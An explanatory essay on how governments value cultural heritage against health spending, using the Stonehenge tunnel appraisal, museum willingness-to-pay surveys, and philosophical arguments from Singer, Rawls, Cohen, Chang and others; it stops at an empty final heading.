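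An analyst has to convert payments over several years into a single sum. The Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending, uses a standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, so a pound counts for less the later it arrives. Another group offered an average of £12.45 a year for three years, which comes to about £36 per person:

$$12.45+\frac{12.45}{1.035}+\frac{12.45}{1.035^2}\approx 36.10$$

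The last step is to multiply the amount per person by the number of people. The table shows the results for six groups, who all put a value on the Natural History Museum but were asked about different ways of paying. The amounts per person come from DCMS. The national totals assume, for illustration, that 40 million adults have not visited recently.

| Way of paying | Average answer | Discounted total per person | National total |
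|---|---|---|---|
| One donation | £13.39 | £13.39 | £0.5 billion |
| Yearly donation for three years | £12.45 a year | £36.09 | £1.4 billion |
| Yearly tax rise for three years | £14.02 a year | £40.64 | £1.6 billion |
| Monthly donation for three years | £2.05 a month | £71.38 | £2.9 billion |
| Yearly donation, no end date | £11.95 a year | £112.59 | £4.5 billion |
| Monthly donation, no end date | £1.89 a month | £144.09 | £5.8 billion |

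The highest total is almost 11 times the lowest, for the same museum. People offered roughly £12 to £14 whether they would pay it once, every year for three years or every year indefinitely. Many probably chose a sum that seemed reasonable for a donation without working out the total. The totals for indefinite payments also depend on how long people expected to pay. The researchers asked them this, and assumed that "for as long as the Museum needs support" meant 30 years. DCMS recommends short, infrequent payments because they give the most cautious figures.

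Analysts also have to decide whether to multiply the amount people offer by the number of households or the number of adults. People who answered for their whole household offered £4.72 for the Museum of Liverpool, which comes to £132 million across roughly 28 million UK households. People who answered only for themselves offered £5.70, which comes to £314 million across roughly 55 million adults.

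Offers for the Museum of Liverpool fell with distance from the museum, then rose, then fell again, and DCMS could not explain why. Offers for the World Museum, in the same city, did not clearly vary with distance. DCMS suggests counting only people who live within the distance at which the initial fall levels off. For a small town's chapel, the choice of boundary could greatly change how much spending is justified. At £5 a head, counting 20,000 local adults would justify spending £100,000, while counting a million adults in the surrounding region would justify £5 million.

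### Thirty-one pence in the pound at Stonehenge

The British government used a survey of this kind when it planned a tunnel at Stonehenge. The A303, a main road to south-west England, passes within 165 metres of the stones and divides the World Heritage Site in two. Highways England, the government company then in charge of major roads, wanted to replace the single carriageway with a dual carriageway that would run past the stones in a 3.3-kilometre tunnel. The figures below come from *Improving the A303 between Amesbury and Berwick Down* (2019), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

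| Benefit or cost | £ million (2010 prices, discounted) |
|---|---|
| Faster and more reliable journeys | 431 |
| Indirect tax revenue | 86 |
| Wider economic effects | 35 |
| Fewer accidents | 4 |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | −86 |
| Vehicle running costs | −82 |
| Delays during construction and maintenance | −35 |
| **Transport and economic benefits** | **353** |
| Heritage value to visitors | 18 |
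| Heritage value to road users | 37 |
| Heritage value to the general population | 900 |
| **All benefits** | **1,307** |
| **Cost of building and maintaining the road** | **1,136** |

Dividing £353 million by £1,136 million gives a benefit-cost ratio of 0.31, or 31p of benefit for every pound. Highways England then added £955 million for heritage, based on what people said they would pay to remove the road from the site. This raised the ratio to 1.15, with heritage making up 73 per cent of the benefits. Counting only the heritage value from visitors and road users would have raised the ratio to just 0.36. The remaining £900 million, presumably most of it non-use value, is about £32 per UK household.

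The ratio was so low to begin with partly because the government has a duty to conserve the site. Highways England therefore could not simply widen the road, and a tunnel costs much more. Leaving heritage out of the benefits would have meant counting the cost of protecting the site but not the value of protecting it.

Even so, the scheme's benefits only narrowly exceeded its costs. The two would have been equal at a heritage value of £783 million, so there would have been no surplus if the survey had overstated the value by 22 per cent. In October 2018 the Department for Transport raised concerns that the value was too high, since people might have named larger sums than they would actually pay. After Highways England did further analysis, the department approved the business case in April 2019, but it still rated the scheme as low value for money and advised decision-makers to treat the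 heritage figure cautiously.

An earlier summary of the survey, quoted in the blog post *The heritage value of Stonehenge tunnel* (2017), put the benefit at £1.3 billion, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of £1.1 billion to £1.4 billion. That figure is net of the compensation that some people would have wanted for putting up with the scheme. The interval covers only the chance that a different sample would have answered differently. If people tend to exaggerate, surveying more of them would narrow the interval without correcting the exaggeration.

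### The wrong Stonehenge?

Opponents' more basic objection was that the survey had priced the wrong thing. Goodwin, in *Presentation by Professor Phil Goodwin*, notes that respondents were valuing a project that "removed the sight and sound of the road" from around the stones. The planning examiners later concluded that the scheme would permanently damage the site's integrity and authenticity. Goodwin takes no position on whether they were right, but argues that their conclusion changes the meaning of the survey's results. Someone who would pay £30 for a quieter Stonehenge might pay nothing for a quieter Stonehenge in a damaged landscape, or might want compensation. Better survey technique would not solve this, because the people who write the scenario must first decide what the project will do.

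UNESCO's World Heritage Committee also had concerns. In response, Highways England looked at a longer tunnel with both ends outside the site. It estimated that this would cost an extra £1.2 billion, which it considered unaffordable, and it thought the added benefit to the site would be small.

The Stonehenge Alliance (2026), which campaigned against the tunnel, has wrongly written that the National Audit Office considered the scheme poor value. The auditors said it was too early to judge value for money. It was the Department for Transport that rated it "poor", and that rating excluded the scheme's heritage benefits.

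The valuation did not determine whether the tunnel would be built. Highways England's *Legal challenge against the project upheld* (2021) reports that the High Court quashed the first planning consent in July 2021, upholding two of the objectors' ten grounds. The government approved the scheme again in July 2023, and campaigners returned to court, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Save Stonehenge v Secretary of State for Transport Press Summary* (2024). On 29 July 2024 the government cancelled the tunnel because it did not have enough money.

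The government withdrew the consent itself in March 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Revocation of the A303 Amesbury to Berwick Down Development Consent Order 2023* (2026). Of the 236 responses to the proposal, 181 supported withdrawal and 49 opposed it. Both sides appealed to heritage, some people writing that the tunnel would have made the site tranquil again and others that it would have done irreversible harm. The department's own reasons were the lack of funding, changed transport priorities and the uncertainty for affected landowners.

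A project with a benefit-cost ratio above one still has to compete for money. The Department for Transport had estimated that its roads programme overall could return £7 for every pound spent. The estimated return on the Stonehenge tunnel was much lower, even with £955 million of heritage value included.

### What a reminder is worth

Survey respondents do not have to pay the amounts they state, so they may state more than they would really give. Researchers try to prevent this by using a "cheap talk" script to warn respondents that people often exaggerate in such surveys and ask them to think about their budgets. When DCMS tested the script on non-visitors to the Natural History Museum, the average offer was £8.43 with the script and £10.95, or 30 per cent more, without it.

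The order of the amounts on the payment card had an even larger effect. People who saw the highest amounts first offered £11.46, or 36 per cent more than people who saw the lowest first. Either effect would be enough to turn the Stonehenge surplus into a loss. But the Stonehenge survey's estimate may not have been too high by that much, because its designers may have taken similar precautions.

Other changes made less difference. Leaving out a promise to answer truthfully raised the average by 7 per cent, and doubling the range of the card raised it by 15 per cent, but both differences could have been due to chance. The promise did make people more certain of their answers.

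DCMS prudently recommends the versions that produce lower figures. But the experiment compared hypothetical answers only with other hypothetical answers, not with real donations, so it cannot show that £8.43 is closer to the truth than £11.46. The main text also describes the £8.43 as a single donation, while the questionnaire in the appendix asks for an annual one. This difference could make the museum's value several times higher or lower, as the table of national totals shows.

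An offer of nothing is also hard to interpret. People who gave this answer often said they could not afford to pay, that the museum should charge for admission, or that the government or sponsors should pay. In the one experiment that also included recent visitors, non-visitors chose lack of interest least often as their reason. Offers rose with household income. As with the Sunday park in the poorer town, a survey of this kind will tend to favour what better-off people want to keep.

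### Does twice as much cost more?

Economists have argued for over thirty years about whether people's survey answers reflect the amount of good a project would do. The argument became heated after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Most Americans would never visit that coast, but many were upset by the damage. The economist Richard Carson and his colleagues, working for the State of Alaska, used a contingent valuation survey to estimate the lost non-use value at $2.8 billion.

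A US government agency then asked a panel led by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, whether such surveys were reliable. In 1993 the panel concluded that a good survey could give courts a starting point for assessing damages, including lost non-use value. Its strict conditions included interviewing people, preferably in person, asking how they would vote on a programme with a stated cost, and reminding them of their budgets and possible substitutes. The panel also warned that a survey would be unreliable if its answers did not vary adequately with the scale of the damage. The museum study, which used online questionnaires and payment cards, would not have met all these conditions.

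Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman replied in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 1994 that the survey answers did not measure people's preferences for the thing in question. The best-known evidence for this view is a survey by William Desvousges and colleagues about birds dying in oil ponds. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Diamond and Hausman argued that respondents may be expressing support for a good cause, or paying for the "warm glow" of having helped, and that neither depends much on the number of birds. They concluded that governments would do better with no number than with one from such a survey.

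DCMS published the results of a similar test in 2026. It asked people what they would pay to prevent either a smaller or a larger loss at the Natural History Museum. The table gives the averages for people who had not visited in the past five years.

| Loss to prevent (smaller or larger) | Smaller loss | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| Closing two galleries in the dinosaur and mammal zone, or all four | £5.55 | £6.18 |
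| Ending free workshops for 110,000 children a year, or for all 220,000 | £4.96 | £5.18 |
| Shortening guaranteed maintenance from 60 years to 50, or to 30 | £5.73 | £5.56 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, although the larger loss was twice the smaller one in the first two rows and three times as large in the third. With more than 400 people in each group, the comparisons could have missed a modest increase in the amount but would probably have detected a doubling.

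Diamond and Hausman also thought that sensible values should add up, so that what someone would pay for two things together equals what they would pay for the first plus what they would pay for the second once they had the first. The museum figures seem unlikely to pass this test either. The answers for the three smaller losses total £16.24, nearly twice the £8.43 that non-visitors in the other experiment offered for the whole museum. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments had different participants and respondents may not have meant their three answers to be added together. But a gap like this is to be expected if people gave each answer as a contribution to a good cause.

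Carson defended the method in the same journal in 2012. He argued that most well-designed surveys find higher values for larger benefits, and that failures to do so often come from poor design. People should also answer more carefully if they believe the survey will affect a real decision and they will have to pay. In an earlier review of 83 studies, he and his colleagues compared survey values with values inferred from behaviour, such as how far people travel to a park. The survey values were about 10 per cent lower on average, so there was no sign that people generally exaggerate in surveys.

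This is good evidence for use value but less helpful for non-use value, because people who never visit a place make no journeys and buy no tickets that could be compared with their answers. The museum survey also falls short of Carson's conditions. In the main version, respondents rated their confidence that policymakers would use the results at only 46 per cent, and the survey asked about a voluntary donation, which nobody can be required to pay.

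DCMS sensibly concludes that there are good grounds for including non-use value when the government appraises a whole museum or monument, but it wants more research before analysts use these surveys to value changes to part of one. Most budget decisions, however, are about parts. If the town turns down the restoration, it will still have a chapel, at least for a while, so it needs to know how much more the chapel would be worth with its wall painting restored. DCMS suggests trying discrete choice surveys, in which people choose between packages with different features and prices. These may make differences in scale easier to notice.

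### Pricing a museum through life satisfaction

Another method avoids asking people about money. In wellbeing valuation, researchers ask how satisfied people are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and then estimate how much a cultural activity and additional income each change the answer. The value of the activity is the amount of money that would have the same effect:

$$\text{value}=\frac{\text{change in life satisfaction from the activity}}{\text{change in life satisfaction from an extra pound}}$$

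The effect of money on life satisfaction is hard to estimate, partly because satisfied people may earn more. DCMS therefore used a standard government value, which in 2025 was £15,900 for a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction lasting a year. If regular gallery visits raised someone's satisfaction by 0.1 points, a year of visits would be worth £1,590. Studies do find that people who visit cultural sites are more satisfied with their lives, but an analyst has to rule out that healthier or happier people just go out more.

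The method works less well for people who don't visit, because nothing in their lives changes. DCMS tried to address this by looking at closures. If people value a library that they never use, its closure might make them slightly less satisfied. Among about 10,300 respondents, the closure of at least one unvisited site was associated with a 0.04-point rise in satisfaction, which was not statistically different from zero. Taken literally, the rise would mean that each closure was worth about £650 a year to each person who did not use the site. The separate results for libraries, theatres, historic buildings and other sites were not statistically different from zero either.

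DCMS rightly says that this does not prove that non-visitors are indifferent. A plausible benefit, such as the Natural History Museum's headline figure of £11.95 a year, is equivalent to 0.00075 points on the ten-point scale. Life satisfaction varies far too much between people for a survey of 10,000 to detect an effect that small. The question about closures may also have been faulty. As worded in the report, it asked people which of the sites they had visited in the past 12 months had since closed, but the analysis needed closures of sites they had not visited.

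An advisor that judged culture by life satisfaction alone would therefore miss most non-use value. The measure is more likely to capture the value of events that people take part in. It detected a benefit from longer Ramadan fasts, for example, but it would probably miss a procession's value to former residents who like knowing that it still takes place.

### What payment leaves out

The Australian economist David Throsby accepts that surveys can measure the economic value of culture, but argues that cultural value is separate. In *Economics and Culture* (2001) he divides it into aesthetic, spiritual, social, historical, symbolic and authenticity value. A wall painting could have little aesthetic value but great historical value, and a single sum of money would not show the difference.

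Throsby gives several reasons why willingness to pay may not capture all of this. People may know too little about a work to judge its worth. They may recognise a quality, such as the spiritual importance of a shrine, but be unable to express it in money. Some value also belongs to a group. A procession may contribute to a town's identity, and adding up what each resident would pay for a personal share of that could miss its shared value. The museum surveys do not settle whether he is right, because they did not cover communal belonging or cultural pride in detail.

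Under his approach, a council would have a separate assessment of cultural value, perhaps from historians and the people who use the chapel, but no formula for comparing it with the clinic's benefits. The council would also have to decide whose judgement counts, and experts may favour the kinds of art they know. In a survey, everyone at least answers the same question, though people with more money can offer larger sums. People also disagree about whether anyone should put a price on such things at all.

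British officials can both put a price on heritage and describe its value in words. The Green Book explicitly allows analysts to include non-use value, and Highways England followed Treasury guidance when it valued Stonehenge. In January 2026, however, DCMS reported that analysts still lacked clear evidence on how to include non-use value for culture, and that appraisals therefore often leave out culture's benefits, which in effect values them at zero. The department plans to issue formal guidance.

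In the meantime, an official who gives a language model an appraisal like the Stonehenge one should include the survey's wording, so the model can assess how reliable the heritage figure is.

A small town is unlikely to have such a figure for its chapel, so the official or the model might borrow one. Multiplying £11.95 by 20,000 adults would value the chapel at £239,000 a year. But people offered £11.95 for a museum with 80 million specimens and 5.7 million visits a year, and the survey did not measure what they would give for a chapel they had never heard of.

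## Should art and heritage be weighed on the same scale as health and poverty?

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argues that money given to a museum would do far more good preventing blindness, and that we can compare the two objectively. If the same reasoning applies to public spending, a town that needs a clinic should let its wall painting decay. Some critics defend public money for art on other grounds, while others deny that art and health can be measured on the same scale.

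### The museum wing and the lottery

In 2013 Singer compared two ways to donate $100,000, in a passage quoted by Dobrzynski (2013) in *Peter Singer Says*. One was to a charity that prevents trachoma, an infection that slowly blinds people, mostly in poor countries. At about $100 a case, the donation would save 1,000 people from 15 years of blindness. The other was towards a $50 million museum wing that a million people a year would visit for 50 years. The donation would cover one five-hundredth of the wing, so the donor could take credit for 100,000 of the visits.

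The choice is therefore between one person's sight and 100 museum visits. To compare them, Singer imagines that one in every 100 people who see the new wing goes blind for 15 years. He says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development* that he would not go. He also would not go if the risk were one in 1,000, and he thinks he would consider it only if the odds were in the millions.

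On these figures a visit costs one dollar. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of blindness for a visit values a million visits as much as one person's sight, so trachoma prevention would be the better use of money as long as it cost less than $1 million a case. Doubts about the $100 estimate therefore hardly affect the comparison.

The lottery puts art and health on one scale without using money. People already accept similar gambles, since anyone who drives to a museum takes a tiny risk of a fatal crash. But the lottery measures only what a visit is worth to the visitor. It leaves out non-use value and the value that Susan Wolf thinks art has apart from benefiting people.

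The argument also depends heavily on how bad blindness is. Suppose the town's clinic would mainly shorten the wait for physiotherapy by a week, and that the same money would let 100 people see the wall painting for every patient the clinic helped. Many people would accept a one-in-100 chance of waiting an extra week to see the painting. The lottery supports preventing severe harm, which is only part of what health services do.

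### From a donor's duty to a council's budget

Singer's case rests on a principle from an essay he wrote in 1971, reprinted in Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Applied to the museum, the argument runs:

1. Going blind from a preventable disease is very bad.
2. A donor can prevent it with money that would otherwise help to build a museum wing.
3. The donor's share of the wing is not of comparable moral importance.
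4. We ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance.

It follows that the donor ought to pay for the eye treatment. Hardly anyone denies the first premise, and the second depends on how well the charity works. The third is harder to establish, because Singer counts failing to promote a comparable moral good as a sacrifice, and a museum's defenders can argue that great art is such a good.

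He also offers a weaker principle, which requires us to prevent something very bad only if we give up nothing morally significant. This principle rules out buying new clothes for fashion, but it doesn't clearly rule out the museum, because people who care about art think its loss is morally significant. The argument against the museum depends on the stronger principle and on a judgement that the art matters much less than people's sight.

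Createquity's *Uncomfortable Thoughts* (2013) identifies two main assumptions in Singer's argument: that money can do objectively more good in one sector than in another, and that we must do as much good as possible. It points out that arts advocates address neither when they reply, as they often do, that culture would decline if every donation went to fighting disease and poverty. One donor moving $100,000 away from the arts would not cause that decline, and a follower of Singer could return to funding art once the cheap ways of preventing suffering had run out.

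Singer does apply his principle to governments. In the 1971 essay he complained that Australia's aid to refugees from East Bengal came to less than a twelfth of the cost of Sydney's new opera house. When the chair of his 2013 talk asked whether policymakers face the same kind of choices as donors, he said they do where government aid is meant to help people in poor countries. His answer leaves open how a government should divide money among its own citizens.

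The principle goes too far for a town council, because it would rule out funding the clinic as well as the chapel. Singer holds that distance makes no moral difference, and at $100 a case, £2 million would save the sight of more than 20,000 people abroad. According to Singer, GiveWell, an organisation that assesses charities, stopped reviewing those working within the United States for much the same reason.

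Anyone who uses his argument only against the chapel has to explain why the money should stay in the town. The natural explanation is that a council has special duties to the residents who elect it and pay its taxes. But then the council is no longer simply required to do the most good, and residents may think those duties include looking after their chapel.

Singer makes a similar allowance for museums in *The logic of effective altruism*. He says that two New York museums would have done more good by spending their building funds on restoring people's sight, but that this would presumably have breached the terms on which they were founded. The allowance concerns what trustees may do with money they hold for a purpose, and it gives no reason to think the new galleries were worth as much as the restored sight.

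### Wanting something badly and needing it

A council could also put the clinic first without trying to do the most good overall. *Preference and Urgency* (Scanlon, 1975) distinguishes two standards for comparing benefits to different people: a subjective one, which depends only on what those people prefer, and an objective one, which depends at least partly on something else, such as whether they are ill or hungry.

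Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than food, but his claim to other people's help in building it is weaker than a claim to help in getting enough to eat. The same would be true of families who skipped meals to pay for a saint's procession. This is a problem for any method that ranks projects by willingness to pay, since the families' sacrifice would count in the procession's favour.

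Scanlon admits that the reasons for preferring an objective standard "seem inconclusive and possibly circular". Porter (2024), in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, reads him as saying that an interest is urgent to the extent that it changes what help other people owe. If so, it is circular to explain why people owe help with food by saying that food is urgent.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a political version, in which each person's most urgent needs come before anyone else's less urgent ones. Applied strictly, this would stop a town from ever paying for a procession, because some resident will always have an untreated illness. A milder version would give urgent needs extra weight, but someone would have to decide how much, which brings back the problem of comparing heritage and health on one scale.

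Scanlon also uses "urgent" and "important" interchangeably, as Porter observes, so urgency in his sense has nothing to do with deadlines. Porter argues that the two are different. A nurse's reasons for giving CPR, for example, stay the same as the minutes pass, but they become more urgent. On Porter's account, urgent reasons require us to stop deliberating and commit ourselves.

The difference matters for heritage because its loss is often permanent. Suppose damp will destroy the wall painting this winter, while the clinic could open next year at the same cost and patients could manage until then. If the council expects new money next year, it can have both by repairing the chapel first, and even someone who thinks health matters far more than art could agree to that.

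### Taxing people who do not share the taste

Some liberals would object to the chapel's grant even if everyone in the town were healthy. They hold that a state should not aim to favour one idea of the good life over others, because citizens reasonably disagree about how to live. Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, calls this the neutrality objection. John Rawls, its most influential source, rejected intrinsic value as a reason to subsidise opera and theatre. Health care is easier to justify, since people need their health whatever they believe about the good life. The clinic would therefore have this advantage even if its benefits were no easier to measure than the chapel's.

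Rawls suggested that governments could still provide such goods through an "exchange branch", in which the people who want something agree to pay for it. If a procession costs £20,000 and 2,000 residents would each give £10, the council could collect the money from them without charging anyone else. But people can watch a procession from the pavement without paying, so some who want it won't admit that they do. Charging spectators would solve that problem but spoil an event meant for the whole town.

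Harry Brighouse argues that when a government pays for something justice does not require, its reasons must be neutral and citizens must be able to see that they are. Arts grants tend to fail this test because they seem to take sides, for example between Christian and Islamic art. To help a poor inner city, Brighouse would redistribute wealth and let the residents spend it as they like, rather than fund arts projects.

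Hume replies that roads would not meet the demand for visible neutrality either. New roads suit some people and bring noise to others, and residents often suspect that politicians chose the route to protect their friends, yet we still let governments build them. This is a good reply, though a grant for a Catholic procession does endorse something that a bypass does not.

The objection may also apply less widely than it first seems. Rawls later applied neutrality only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, so in principle a council could fund a chapel because it is beautiful. Jonathan Quong, another liberal, however, extends neutrality to everyday decisions, including where to build a park.

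Other philosophers reject the taxpayer's complaint. The Other Journal's *Art in Public* (2009) discusses Joel Feinberg's indignant taxpayer, who refuses to pay for art that doesn't benefit her. Feinberg answers that art has intrinsic value, but a taxpayer who wants something in return has no reason to care about that. A critic, Manning, replies that justice doesn't entitle people to a return on every project their taxes support. That seems right, since people without children pay for schools. It doesn't answer Rawls, though, because he could say that everyone has an interest in living among educated people.

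Nagel answers Rawls directly. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Liberal arts* (2026), he holds that a state can be justified in using taxes to support things that are good in themselves. This would let the council restore the wall painting for the reason its admirers give. But officials then have to decide which things are good in themselves, and they may choose badly or choose what people like themselves enjoy.

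### Art as a shared language

In "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985), Ronald Dworkin tries to defend public support for the arts while agreeing that no government should assume that looking at a Titian is a better way to live than watching football. His argument concerns the culture as a whole rather than particular works. He compares a culture's resources to a language, which can be rich or poor. People who never visit a gallery still use that language, so they benefit when the arts enrich it. He concludes that we should think of ourselves as trustees who must pass on a culture with many possibilities in it.

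*State arts funding* questions whether people who dislike high culture gain enough from its influence on popular culture. It also doubts that Dworkin stays neutral, since some people would prefer a simpler culture with fewer possibilities. Noël Carroll, another critic of Dworkin, objects that many activities besides art enrich the way people interpret the world.

Dworkin's argument would support preserving the last procession of its kind more strongly than preserving one painted chapel among many. It requires trustees to leave something behind, but it doesn't determine how much, or how many patients should wait as a result.

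Hume offers a more modest version, in which art helps people understand neighbours who live differently. Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*, for example, gives white readers some sense of what black Americans lived through under segregation. Everyone, including people who read no novels, benefits from living among people who understand one another. In the same way, cheaper trains mainly help people who live near a station, but everyone breathes the cleaner air.

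Hume adds the strict condition that supporters must be able to show that arts funding serves this purpose effectively compared with the alternatives. A council might find that language classes do more for mutual understanding than a restored chapel. Both defences persuade the sceptical taxpayer by treating art as a means to something else, so they protect a particular painting only as long as it serves that purpose well.

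### Keeping what already exists

The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended heritage on grounds that do not depend on its effects. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. One reason is that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. Another is that a thing may have a special relation to us. He also suggests, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit ourselves.

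If a developer offered to replace the chapel with a building that every expert considered slightly finer, someone who wanted as much value as possible should accept. Cohen would refuse. He called conservatism "an expensive taste" because it means giving up value to avoid sacrificing valuable things. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as "non-absolute", so a sufficiently better replacement could justify the loss.

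Philosophy, et cetera's *Question of Conservatism* (2008) objects that Cohen has turned an understandable attachment into a principle. We would not swap the people we love for others we might get on with even better, but this may only show that love distorts our preferences, which is often fortunate. The objection is weaker if the chapel's value comes partly from its history. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that someone who wants the best outcome can treat historical significance as a source of final value. Keeping the old building might then produce more value than replacing it, because a new one would lack that history. Sass also allows that we may have stronger reasons to preserve historic things than to create new ones.

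Cohen's argument does not support Singer's museum wing, because the wing does not exist yet. It applies to the chapel and the procession, but it would apply equally to an old cottage hospital that the council wanted to close. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), Cohen declines to say how far his principle should be followed in practice when it conflicts with others. He says philosophers care more about which ingredients go into the cake than about the proportions, but a council with a fixed budget needs to know the proportions.

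### Different kinds of value

Perhaps no correct proportions exist. An article in Public Discourse, an online journal, argues against Singer that we cannot simply call preventing blindness the better outcome, because sight and art are different goods and we lose something of real value whichever we choose. But two goods can differ in kind and still be easy to choose between, as a hospital and a bag of sweets are, so the difference alone does not establish the article's conclusion.

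Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. We use a tool, respect a person and appreciate a painting. Prices suit things we value for use, because we will happily swap one for another that works as well. If a council priced a procession and then replaced it with a cheaper funfair, it would be valuing the procession in the wrong way, even if the survey behind the price were accurate.

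Anderson thinks we can often choose sensibly without working out which option contains more value. Someone who misses a concert to sit with a sick friend doesn't need to compare the value of the friend with the value of the music. But a council setting a budget has to decide how much to spend. Anderson's theory explains what is wrong with the funfair, but is much less help in deciding whether the chapel should get £400,000 or £600,000.

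In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), Mark Sagoff argues that economists are wrong to measure people's beliefs about what their community should do by asking what they would pay, because such beliefs call for reasons and debate. He describes asking his students about a plan for a Disney ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more would have gone to the resort, yet nearly all of them thought the government was wrong to approve it. They wanted to ski as consumers but believed as citizens that the valley should stay as it was.

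This may explain why some people in the museum surveys offered no money themselves but said the government should pay. They could have been answering as citizens when the question was meant for consumers. But asking people as citizens doesn't make the budget larger. A majority might also vote to end a procession that means a great deal to a few hundred people. A survey of willingness to pay would at least record how much those few hundred people cared.

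### Neither better, worse nor equal

In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. The town's choice illustrates her reasoning. Suppose the council cannot say whether restoring the chapel is better or worse than opening a clinic for 1,000 patients. If the two were equal, adding one patient would make the clinic better. But the council probably still couldn't say which was better if the clinic served 1,001 patients, so the original options were not equal.

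Chang argues that the two can still be compared. Restoring the chapel is clearly better than spending the same money on a clinic for five patients. If we add patients one at a time, it is hard to believe that a single extra patient makes comparison impossible. The chapel and the larger clinic must therefore be comparable, and Chang says that they are "on a par". Her own example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and a bad painter plays the role of the five-patient clinic.

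If she is right, Singer could be correct about trachoma and the town could still face a choice with no best answer. A clinic that saved hundreds of lives would be better than the chapel, and a tiny one would be worse. For some range of sizes in between, neither the clinic nor the chapel would be better. Assigning a fixed value to each patient cannot represent this, because one extra patient would then break any tie.

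One objection is that the council may not know which option is better, and that more thought or better information would settle it. Another is that parity lets people make a series of reasonable choices that leaves them worse off. The council could give up a clinic for 1,001 patients in favour of the chapel, then give up the chapel for a clinic that treats 1,000. Each step would be permissible, but the council would end up treating one fewer patient and gain nothing in return. It is reasonable to ask the council to avoid this by remembering what it has already turned down.

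### The price in every budget

Economists reply that every budget implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone states it. If the council spends £1 million on the chapel when the same money would have given residents 50 more years of healthy life, it has treated the chapel as worth at least 50 healthy years, even if it refuses to put a value on the chapel.

Bakhshi, Freeman and Hitchen (2009), in *Measuring intrinsic value*, make this argument to people who work in the arts. Money spent on the arts cannot go to other services, such as health and education, which have intrinsic value too. Someone who wants the arts exempted from economic tests is asking for that money without considering what society would lose. They also reject the idea that economics recognises only side effects such as jobs, because economists count enjoyment itself, such as the pleasure people get from eating chocolate.

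Bakhshi and colleagues rely mainly on a 1982 survey in Sydney, in which Throsby and fellow economist Glenn Withers asked people what they would pay in taxes to support the arts. Even people who took no part in the arts valued them, though one of the researchers had expected to find that arts funding was "a middle class rip-off". Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that surveys like this can measure the public's own estimate of art's intrinsic value, in a form that allows fair comparison with other spending.

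That conclusion depends on what "intrinsic" means. Wolf and Nagel had in mind how good art is, while such surveys show, at best, how much people want it. The difference may not matter much for a democratic council, since it answers to residents.

A budget choice does not necessarily reveal a hidden price for heritage or health. In 1971, Singer inferred from British spending on Concorde that the government valued a supersonic airliner more than thirty times as highly as the lives of nine million refugees. But budgets also reflect contracts, laws and bargaining, and a single choice sets only a lower limit on the value placed on the winning project. If a council chose a chapel over a clinic this year and reversed that choice next year on the same figures, its decisions would not reflect a consistent price.

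Economists would call such a council irrational, and sometimes they would be right. A council that pays £50,000 for a year of healthy life at one clinic but refuses to pay £10,000 for one at another could improve health without spending more by moving money to the second. This is a strong argument for a common measure within health, where both clinics provide the same good. It applies to a choice between a clinic and a chapel only for someone who already accepts that there is a correct rate of exchange between what the two provide.

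### Means, ends and metrics

The economist Mariana Mazzucato (2025) wants to move past the debate over whether culture's value is intrinsic or instrumental, and argues in *The Public Value of Arts and Culture* that it can be both. She cites an estimate that every £1 generated by arts and culture in England leads to another £1.23 elsewhere in the economy, but thinks such figures miss culture's most important role, which is to help people imagine what economic growth should be for. Local authority spending per person on culture in England fell by 48 per cent between 2009–10 and 2022–23.

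In an interview with the Green European Journal, Mazzucato answers the charge that her approach still makes culture serve the economy. She says culture shapes the economy and can be a goal in its own right. Her example is Barbados, whose government adopted six national missions, including one on culture. But the stated aim of that mission is a social effect, a society of active citizens who feel empowered in the country's development. Mazzucato also lists empathy, imagination and belonging as "intrinsic" benefits of the arts. Art produces these too, so both sides she wants to reconcile defend it by its effects.

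Mazzucato's case is stronger as an argument about poverty. In Iztapalapa, a poor borough of Mexico City, the local government built public centres called Utopías, which combine art, sport, gardens and social services. Brighouse would presumably have preferred to give the residents the money. Mazzucato argues that beautiful public places show people they deserve dignity and encourage them to take part in civic life. No resident could buy such a place with a cash grant, so the two policies are not interchangeable. Researchers could test whether the centres have the effects she describes. Treating art and poverty relief as competitors can also obscure the fact that poor people want beauty too.

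Mazzucato calls for new ways of measuring culture's wider effects. C. Thi Nguyen's "Value Capture" (2024) suggests a danger in any such measure, however broad. Nguyen describes people who begin with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and let that version guide them instead. Someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count. Institutions like numbers because they are easy to compare across places, but that ease comes from removing local detail.

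ArtsJournal makes a similar complaint about American cultural policy, where officials who are reluctant to judge excellence pursue "arts participation" instead. If the grant for a saint's procession depended on attendance, the organisers might move it to a bank holiday and add a fairground. A few years later they might think of it as an event for drawing crowds, without anyone having decided that the saint no longer mattered. Nguyen's argument is no reason to stop counting, since a clinic that ignored its death rate would be dangerous. The risk is greatest where the number captures least of what people care about.

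### What these views ask of an advisor

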